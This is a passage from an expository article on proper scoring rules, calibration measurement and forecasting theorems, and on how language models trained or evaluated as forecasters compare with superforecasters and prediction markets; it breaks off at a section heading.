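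These weights can be understood in terms of decisions. Suppose a guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm is at least 0.5%. That threshold makes sense if a missed harm is 199 times as bad as a needless block. A wrong forecast changes the decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the right one. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that one method of comparing forecasters covers both the proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two options. Buja and colleagues describe every proper rule as a mixture of such decision problems, one for each threshold, with w determining how much each threshold counts.

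The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Reporting 0.1% when the truth is 1% leads to a wrong decision only for thresholds between those two numbers, which cover less than a hundredth of the scale. Reporting 60% when the truth is 50% leads to wrong decisions over a tenth of the scale, often by a wider margin.

| Real probability | Reported | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
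| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0000000081 | 0.00014 |

The Brier score barely penalizes errors about rare events. Forecasting 0.1% for a 1% risk adds less than a hundredth as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 60% for a fair coin toss, whereas under the log score it adds about 70% as much. Even if the rare event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998 and one who said 1% gets 0.980, which are both very poor and nearly equal.

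The log score doesn't solve the problem entirely. In the last row of the table, the forecaster again understates the risk tenfold, but the expected penalty is a hundred times smaller than in the row above because the risk itself is a hundred times smaller. The weights also reflect only how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, not how bad either is in absolute terms. If one question concerns a ruined batch of medicine and another the loss of a city, someone has to decide separately to give the second question more weight.

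The log score's strictness near zero also has a drawback. Buja and colleagues warn that it can put so much emphasis on both ends of the scale that a model too simple to fit the whole scale fits both ends badly. They therefore describe a family of rules that weight each threshold q by q<sup>α−1</sup>(1−q)<sup>β−1</sup>, so a designer can choose α and β to emphasize the thresholds that matter. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score up to a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. When both are large, the weight concentrates around α/(α+β). They expect this tailoring to help simple models most, because a model flexible enough to get every probability right would not have to fit one part of the scale worse to fit another better.

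### Training language models under five rules

To test whether the choice of rule matters for a large language model, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B under five strictly proper rules, keeping the data and settings the same. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software the team used to build the question set.

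The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and were about outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead. One was whether the March 2026 report would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in US consumer prices. The model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date, reasoned about them and gave a probability. The answer was yes for 27.0% of the 7,076 training questions and 28.5% of the 965 test questions.

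For each training question the model wrote eight answers. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Besides the log and Brier scores, Turtel and colleagues used the spherical score, which divides the improper rule from the die example by √(q² + (1−q)²) to make it proper. The other two rules came from the family that Buja and colleagues describe. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on probabilities around 12%, and Beta(8,8) on those around 50%.

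The table gives the results on the test questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. The last column measures discrimination, which is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.

| Training rule | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Discrimination |
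|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 |

Every rule improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. For comparison, a forecaster who gave every question a probability of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Calibration improved most, with ECE falling by more than half under the log rule, while discrimination rose only slightly. Beta(8,8), which gives almost no weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, did worst and left calibration nearly as poor as before.

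Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias, more information and less random noise. Less bias accounted for more than half of it under every rule. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, so a good part of what they learned was probably that most events in such questions do not happen. This is useful but specific to a particular set of questions.

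The differences between the best rules are much less certain, because the main comparison trained only once with each rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training three times, log training did slightly better even on the Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. Its average ECE was also better, at 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

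Another difference persisted. Brier training produced forecasts that were more informative about the outcome, while log training produced less noisy ones. Noise matters more when a system acts on each forecast, as a guardrail does, than when someone can average many of them.

The experiment reveals very little about small risks. To prevent infinite penalties, Turtel and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. Forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million therefore earned the same reward, which gave the model no incentive to distinguish them. They acknowledge that this limit punishes overconfidence at the low end less than the full log score would. Beta(2,8) doesn't solve this problem either. Although it emphasizes low probabilities, it gives errors at probabilities below about 1.5% less weight than the Brier score does when both rules are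 scaled to the same total weight.

### How training can undo a proper rule

Turtel and colleagues also modified the training algorithm. The standard version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), divides the scores in each group by their spread. They left this step out to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and the model's two forecasts for it are 0.1% and 1%. In 99 cases out of 100 the event doesn't happen, and the lower forecast scores slightly better. In the remaining case the higher forecast scores much better. Dividing by the spread would make these differences the same size, so training would favour the lower forecast even though the higher one is correct.

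A proper rule works because that one large difference outweighs the 99 small ones. Dividing by the spread makes all hundred differences the same size, so the model learns to forecast 0.1%, and then even lower probabilities. The log or Brier score then works like the improper rule under which the best forecast for a die was 0%.

*OpenForecaster*, a post about the eight-billion-parameter model from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, describes a different difficulty. The model's developers also left out the division by the spread, but most of their questions, such as who would become chief executive of Procter & Gamble by the end of July 2025, had no list of possible answers. The model had to supply an answer and the probability that it was right. Under their version of the Brier score, a probability of zero scored zero, and a probability of 100% scored plus one if the answer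 was right and minus one if it was wrong.

After training on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on 40% of samples. Like Bruno's forecasts, these answers were honest but useless. The developers suspect that the score discouraged the model from exploring hard questions, and the arithmetic supports this. On a squared-error scale with those end points, a name with a 5% chance of being right earns at most 0.0025 on average, hardly more than answering "Unknown".

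The developers solved this problem by adding a reward for a correct answer. This reward depends on the name given as the answer, not on the stated probability, so reporting an honest probability is still the best policy. Rewarding accuracy alone had made the Brier score worse, but combining the two rewards gave better accuracy and calibration than either reward alone.

The developers trained their final model on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 later questions, about events from May to August 2025, it was competitive with models of more than 100 billion parameters in both accuracy and Brier score. Training could make the model worse when the developers did not remove passages that gave the answer away. They attribute this to the model learning to look for the answer in the question.

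### Should the target be the outcome or the market price?

A single outcome is a noisy training signal. If a die lands on six, a proper score gives the highest reward to a forecast of 100% and a lower one to the correct forecast of 1/6. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) argues that this noise is the main reason other attempts around the same time to train small models on outcomes had weaker results. Levy instead took the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on the prediction market Polymarket and treated the current price as the right answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model.

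To isolate the effect of noise, Levy used school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He rewarded one model for getting close to the answer. A second model had to learn from a random yes or no, with the answer as the percentage chance of a yes. In one run the second model did nearly as well as the first, but in the other it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for correct formatting. Luck in the draws evidently matters a great deal at this scale.

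Noise is a particularly serious problem for rare events. If a training set contains 100 independent questions, each with a real probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, and then every question pushes the forecasts towards zero. But for ordinary news questions, later results are evidence against Levy's pessimism, since thousands of outcomes were enough to improve both GPT-OSS-120B and the much smaller OpenForecaster model. Levy's description of GRPO also includes the division by the spread, which distorts learning from random outcomes but not from a fixed price, so some of the trouble may have come from the algorithm rather than the outcomes.

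A market price is itself a forecast, so a model that learns to match prices learns what the market gets wrong as well as what it gets right, and more data cannot fix this. Levy's main comparison measures distance from the market, so copying the market's mistakes would improve a model's score.

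## What does a good calibration record prove?

Clara used only two probabilities, so anyone could check her forecasts by counting wet days. Most forecasters use dozens of probabilities, some only once, so their records are harder to check.

### How do people measure calibration?

The usual method is to sort forecasts into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. A *reliability diagram* plots the average forecast horizontally and the observed frequency vertically. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points form a line flatter than the diagonal, because events given 90% might happen 75% of the time and events given 10% might happen 25% of the time. Dmitri, who said 60% on wet days and 40% on dry ones, produces a line steeper than the diagonal. Bruno, who always said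 30%, produces a single point on the diagonal.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal. If group k contains n<sub>k</sub> of the N forecasts, with an average forecast of p<sub>k</sub> and an observed frequency of f<sub>k</sub>, then

ECE = Σ (n<sub>k</sub>/N) × |f<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>|

Bruno and Clara both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. Anna and Dmitri both have an ECE of 0.40, but Dmitri's forecasts fully separate the days when the event happened from the days when it didn't. Anna said 70% every day, so her forecasts don't separate them at all.

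The result also depends on how the tester groups the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 5% for one hundred events and 15% for another hundred, and ten events in each set happen. Both forecasts are off by five points. But if the tester puts them in the same group, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 10%, so the measured error is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this kind of cancellation, and *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, chance aside, grouping can make the error look smaller but not larger.

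Errors are less likely to cancel out within narrower groups, but these groups contain fewer forecasts, so luck matters more. If a calibrated forecaster says 10% on 100 independent questions, the observed frequency has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Between 4 and 16 events would be unremarkable, and a forecaster whose "10%" events really happened 6% of the time would usually fall in that range too. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 900 forecasts.

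Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, gaps due to luck add up instead of cancelling. Ten forecasts of 50% from a perfectly calibrated forecaster will differ from the observed frequency by 12 points on average, and a hundred will differ by 4. On Turtel and colleagues' test of 965 questions in ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.03. Their log-trained model had an ECE of 0.043, which is not far above that.

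Calibration is also harder to measure for language models because they tend to give a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's ECE on a general-knowledge exam differed by up to about 13% between ten groups and twenty. Most of its answers were values such as 95% or 100%, so small shifts in the group boundaries moved many of them at once. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids nearly empty groups by putting equal numbers of forecasts in each. But where forecasts are scarce, these groups cover a wide range of probabilities, so opposite errors can cancel again.

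According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate calibration error from a finite sample without some assumption about the forecaster. If a forecaster never gives the same number twice, each number can be compared with only one outcome, so the tester has to assume that nearby forecasts can be treated similarly.

### What does the Brier score add?

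Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Elsa says 50% every day. Felix says 90% on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Elsa's Brier score is 0.25 and Felix's is 0.09.

Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) explains the difference by dividing the score into three parts. Take all the days with the same forecast p, and let f be the share of them that were wet. By the same algebra as for the expected Brier score, their average squared error is (p−f)² + f(1−f). The first term comes from giving the group the wrong number, and the second from mixing wet and dry days in one group. If r is the share of all days that were wet, averaging over the groups gives

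Brier score = r(1−r) + average of (p−f)² − average of (f−r)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the weather, which is the same for every forecaster in the town. The second is the calibration error, and the third measures discrimination. Felix's two groups each differ from the overall frequency by 0.4, so his discrimination term is 0.16 and his score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Elsa has only one group, so her discrimination term is 0. The same calculation gives the scores of the first four forecasters.

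| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Bruno | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Clara | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Dmitri | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Elsa | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Felix | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Dmitri's whole score comes from calibration error, which a listener who knows his habits can remove, but nobody can do the same for Bruno. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note more generally that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve discrimination. ECE may therefore fall only because somebody has relabelled the forecasts, even though the predictor has learned nothing about which events will happen.

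*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition from squared error to other proper scores. In small samples, though, the decomposition overstates how well forecasters discriminate. If a forecaster gives a different probability every day, each group contains one day and its frequency is either 0 or 1, so discrimination looks perfect and the whole penalty is attributed to miscalibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* shows that the usual calculation overestimates how much recalibration could improve the score.

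### Why does a coherent forecaster expect to be calibrated?

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid studied a coherent forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before forecasting again. A tester selects days by any rule that uses only information available when the forecast is made, such as all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a wet one. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain (probability 1) that, if the rule keeps selecting days forever, the gap between the average forecast and the share of wet days among them will shrink to zero. This is because the forecaster expects the difference between outcome and forecast to average zero each day, whatever has happened before, and so expects errors in opposite directions to cancel out in the long run.

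This certainty follows from coherence alone, so it is no evidence about the weather. In a published reply, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent but would probably turn out to be wrong within a few days.

Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature they consider equally likely to be too high or too low, and 80% of days turn out warmer. A coherent forecaster has to attribute this to bad luck, even though the obvious remedy is to raise the forecasts, because their own probabilities treat the errors as independent tosses of a fair coin. Dawid concluded that forecasters should be ready to correct themselves anyway, although doing so is incoherent. He saw no such dilemma for a statistical system, because its users never thought it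 infallible and will modify or discard it when its record is poor. A predictor like the one in Scientist AI is a system of this kind, and people outside it have to check its probabilities against outcomes.

Lasting miscalibration discredits the forecaster's model. If the model includes the process that really generates the weather, and the prior doesn't rule that process out, then under mild conditions the forecasts approach the real probabilities and will be calibrated.

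A good calibration record does much less to confirm a forecaster's probabilities than a bad one does to refute them. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of all other days. After r wet days out of n, the forecast is (r+1)/(n+2), which approaches the long-run frequency of wet days. The record will look calibrated even if wet days come in runs. A tester will see the mistake only by looking separately at the days that follow a wet day.

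Dawid's theorem also applies only when the forecaster gets prompt feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that without it, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if the events seem independent to that forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 60% chance in each of fifty districts because one national swing will decide nearly all of them. That forecaster should expect the party to win about fifty districts or about none, not thirty.

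### Can a forecaster who knows nothing be calibrated?

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) did, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, by describing weather that depends on the forecast. After a forecast x of up to 50%, it rains with probability x + 50%, and after a higher forecast it rains with probability 100% − x. Rain then follows 80% of the forecasts of 30%, and 30% of the forecasts of 70%. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) discusses a simpler version, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

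The argument shows that any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, coherent or not, can fail to be calibrated. Share prices and opponents can respond to forecasts, though rain does not. A calibrated record from a fixed rule therefore depends on the world as well as the rule, so it is at least weak evidence that the rule fits the world.

Randomising the forecasts changes the result. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can choose forecasts partly at random can get as close to calibration as desired on any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about what produces them. This holds even if each outcome depends on all the earlier forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on the current random draw.

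*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and tries to keep the calibration error low, while Nature tries to make it high. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy, including any randomising, could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted number, and over a long series the error would be small. By the minimax theorem, knowing the opponent's strategy in advance gives no advantage in a game like this, provided both sides can randomise. So some randomised strategy must keep the error just as small against every possible sequence, without that knowledge.

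This proof doesn't construct the strategy, but Foster and Hart (2022) remark in *Calibeating* that some procedures that achieve calibration are extremely simple. One is to randomise between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose there have been six more wet days than expected among the days with a forecast of 40%, and three fewer than expected among those with a forecast of 50%. The forecaster now says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. If it rains, saying 40% increases the surplus and saying 50% reduces the shortfall. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. Each forecast's probability is inversely proportional to its error, so the expected increase in one error and the expected reduction in the other nearly cancel whether or not it rains. Unless some forecast is already exactly right on average, such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0% can never be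 followed by too little rain, or a forecast of 100% by too much.

This forecaster never looks at the sky, so a calibrated record is compatible with complete ignorance of the weather. Against the worst possible weather, though, building such a record takes a long time. The 1998 method keeps the total calibration error over T forecasts to the order of T<sup>2/3</sup>. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T<sup>2/3</sup>*, lowered the exponent to about 0.663. Leaving constant factors aside, either exponent gives an average error of about 10 percentage points after a thousand forecasts and about 1 point after a million. In ordinary weather, Bruno needs no such method and can be calibrated at once by looking up the climate.

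The hedging procedure requires each outcome before the next forecast. A language model with fixed weights can't use it when answering a thousand separate questions without receiving any of the results. If that model's forecasts turn out to be calibrated, it probably had at least rough information about how often such events happen, but Bruno had that too.

### Would a stricter test expose ignorance?

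A tester can require calibration on chosen parts of the record as well as on the whole. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered days taken separately. The tester can show that the forecaster has missed the pattern by checking the days that follow two dry ones, which are all wet.

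Adding more such rules makes the test harder but never decisive. In their survey, Foster and Vohra describe a proof by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a randomising forecaster can eventually satisfy every rule that a computer program could apply. They explain that an ignorant forecaster will be able to look back at some distant date and see that past forecasts fitted past outcomes, but only truly knowing the weather guarantees that future forecasts will fit as well.

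In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test is very likely to pass someone who knows the real probabilities, then someone who knows nothing can also be very likely to pass it. The reason is clearest for a one-day test, which has to pass almost any forecast because each one would be correct in some possible world. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, since a secret test is equivalent to a random choice among known ones. Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) extended the result to practically any test that compares an endless series of next-day forecasts with the outcomes.

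One way around these theorems depends on limits to computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a fast test in which the outcomes can spell out a large number followed by its factors. The test fails anyone who didn't give a high probability to the correct factors, so an ignorant forecaster would have to be able to factor large numbers to pass. The strategies that the theorems guarantee for ignorant forecasters may therefore be far too slow for anyone to carry out.

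Testers can also require the forecaster to state a complete theory in advance, including what it would predict after events that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, built a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot rely on passing. According to Foster and Vohra, a related test may take extremely long to expose an ignorant forecaster. Testers can at least give a stored AI model hypothetical histories and record its answers, which would be hard to do thoroughly with a human expert.

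The most practical solution is to add a second forecaster. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) group the periods by both forecasts. In the months when one forecaster gave a rise in unemployment a 40% chance and the other gave it 30%, unemployment can't have risen both 40% and 30% of the time. If they keep disagreeing like this, at least one of them must fail. A forecaster who knows the real probabilities is certain to pass in the long run. When tested alongside such an expert, an ignorant forecaster fails in all but a set of possible worlds that is small in a technical sense. Without an expert, the guarantees are weaker. A stricter version of the test prevents several ignorant forecasters from all passing, but it also fails some true experts.

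Proper scores are also most informative when used to compare forecasters. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect if each day's weather is a fair coin toss, but it is a poor score if wet and dry days alternate. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell from the score alone how much the forecaster knows. If a rival scores 0.09 on the same days, the tester learns that the weather was more predictable than a coin toss and that the first forecaster missed this.

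### Can forecasters gain calibration without losing what they know?

Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that experts should be judged by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. An expert could guarantee calibration by running one of the procedures that use no knowledge of the weather, but this would discard everything the expert knows. Foster and Hart instead keep the expert's grouping of days by forecast and correct the probabilities. They replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert gave that same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the next 70% becomes 40%.

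Foster and Hart proved that in the long run this correction beats the expert's Brier score by at least the expert's calibration error, and they named it *calibeating*. The result holds for any weather, even if the frequencies never stabilize. Learning the corrections along the way worsens the score only slightly, by less than 0.01 with eleven possible forecasts and 10,000 days. The correction works almost immediately for Dmitri, turning his 60% into 100% and his 40% into 0% after one wet day and one dry day. Bruno's forecasts stay close to 30%. The method needs outcomes for each forecast value, so it can't help with questions that never resolve.

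These results concerned squared error. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, found that calibration carries over to other bounded proper rules: if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under all of them. This excludes the log score, which is unbounded. In practice, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts at face value could not have done better by switching to a different action whenever a particular number came up. This holds for any decision whose possible losses are bounded, but the guarantee weakens as the stakes rise. With a typical calibration error of one point, it allows an average loss of a percent or two of the largest loss at stake. That is negligible when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not when a city could be lost.

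Calibeating under one scoring rule does not guarantee calibeating under another. Foster and Hart give an example with ten days, five of them wet. The first forecaster says 20% on five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on the other five, four of which are wet. The second says 100% on two wet days, 0% on two dry days and 50% on the remaining six, three of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has a better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but a worse spherical loss, 0.1757 against 0.1754.

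The two forecasters are useful for different decisions. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% will make two mistakes with the first forecaster and three with the second. Someone who cancels an event only when rain is nearly certain learns nothing useful from the first forecaster, but can rely on the second on two days.

On three of the days when the second forecaster says 50%, the first says 20%, and all three are dry. The second forecaster is calibrated overall but not on the days when the other one knew more. Foster and Hart's remedy resembles the test with two forecasters. It requires calibration within every combination of the two forecasts. A forecaster can achieve this by running a separate calibration procedure for each number that the rival gives. The resulting forecasts do at least as well as the rival's under every bounded proper rule,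 and a person who has them loses nothing by ignoring the rival. But if each forecaster can give eleven different forecasts, there are 121 combinations, and each needs enough resolved questions.

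## How well do people and language models score on questions that have resolved?

Collecting a record long enough to show calibration takes years. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reported the first large one for political events, covering 284 experts who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. From the 1980s onwards they gave probabilities for events such as elections, wars and recessions, often years ahead. As a group they were less accurate than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. They were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they considered certain did not.

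### The forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran tournaments in which five teams competed to predict geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat a prediction market inside the intelligence services by 25 or 30%, although the professional analysts trading there had classified information. The project called its best members "superforecasters". According to Karvetski's *Superforecasters* (2021), they routinely placed in the top 2% for accuracy.

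All these margins measure accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017) examined calibration over three years of the same tournament. The forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and the gap came mainly from their most confident forecasts. As news came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

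That is far better than the record of Tetlock's experts, but the tasks also differed. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, the forecasters could revise their answers, and they knew that every answer would count towards a score.

### Events that can happen at any time

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) found that calibration depends on whether a question resolves on a fixed date, as an election does, or is about an event that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as a war or a resignation. The study compared 775 yes-or-no Metaculus questions of the first kind with 798 of the second. The median forecast was for 118 days ahead. Elections and other political questions were more common in the fixed-date group, while questions about economics, geopolitics, health and technology were more common in the other.

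When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if its date was fixed, but only 17.1% of the time if its timing was open. To check whether different people or topics explained the difference, Hoga and Lehmann compared how each of 202 active forecasters did on the two kinds of question, and reweighted the questions so that the topics matched. The difference remained. Their fitted lines imply these average forecasts:

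| How often such events happen | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, open timing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

Overall accuracy barely shows the problem. Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on questions with open timing, against 0.002 on the others.

Hoga and Lehmann attribute the bias to impatience. If an event can happen early but only the deadline can rule it out, forecasters may be rewarded soon for a high forecast but must wait until the deadline to be rewarded for a low one. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and values an early reward 1 + r times as much as a late one. If the event will happen early or not at all, the best report is p(1+r)/(1+pr), which is higher than p.

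Impatience may not be the whole explanation. By this formula, raising a forecast from 70% to 79% requires an r of about 0.6, so the forecaster would have to value points now about 60% more than points a few months later. People may also expect change to come sooner than it does. Hoga and Lehmann consider such a mental bias implausible, because forecasts tend to be too low when a question asks whether something will *not* happen. But a person who overestimates the chance that a minister will resign will also underestimate the chance that the minister will stay, so this evidence seems to fit both explanations.

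### Do language models know when their answers are right?

Early work on language models tested their confidence in answers to exam questions rather than in forecasts. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. The larger models were close to calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format.

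OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then showed that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could damage this calibration. On part of the MMLU exam, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. A likely reason is that pretraining uses the log score, which is proper, whereas post-training rewards answers that people prefer. After post-training, a high probability for option B may mean only that the model is very likely to answer B, not that B is likely to be correct.

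Users now mostly see the confidence that a model states in words, which can be much too high. In the first evaluation on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test released in early 2025, the models stated high confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong, and every model had a calibration error above 70%.

The choice of questions explains part of that result, because the exam's creators kept only questions that leading models had answered incorrectly. Even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident on a set of its own mistakes, just as Clara would if someone scored her 90% forecasts of rain only on the days that stayed dry. The result does show that the models' stated confidence did not fall when the questions became extremely hard.

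### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated data on armed conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages.

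In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The p-value for the difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters was 0.41, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which the institute says no AI system had done before.

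A small or noisy sample can produce a p-value of 0.41 even when one forecaster is better, so that value doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Parity here means equal accuracy, which two forecasters can reach with different combinations of calibration and discrimination.

#### The human baseline

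The human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team, sells superforecasting, but its objection is fair because ForecastBench compares AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made on one occasion two years earlier, without their usual method.

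Good Judgment also criticises the questions. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) had already found that 3,220 of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they counted came from one database of armed conflicts. These questions followed a few templates, such as whether the number of conflicts in a region would increase. Skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting a one-off political crisis.

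#### The price in the prompt

On the market questions, forecasters see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system that can't forecast at all could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, measured how much models' accuracy improves when they are given the market price. ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores about 50. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have done better by copying the price unchanged, which would have scored 70.9.

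Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple testing. This test is somewhat harsher than the title suggests, because the price on the due date was newer and more accurate than the one the forecasters had seen. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

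Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest to beating the market. Each beats it if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because other people had singled them out before the analysis. It therefore seems likely that both added something to the market price, while most AI systems added nothing or made it worse. There was often little to add, since half of the market questions were priced within five points of 0% or 100%.

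A close match with the price also doesn't prove copying, because forecasters who know a subject well tend to agree. The superforecasters used the price too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed "about right".

Good Judgment cites a Federal Reserve decision in September 2025 as part of its evidence for human superiority. Its superforecasters stayed at 100% for an interest-rate cut while the market's probability was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. The superforecasters scored better on that question, but the outcome is almost no evidence about calibration. If the market's probability of about 92% was right, a forecaster who said 100% would have scored better than the market about eleven times out of twelve.

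### How do models compare with professionals on the same questions?

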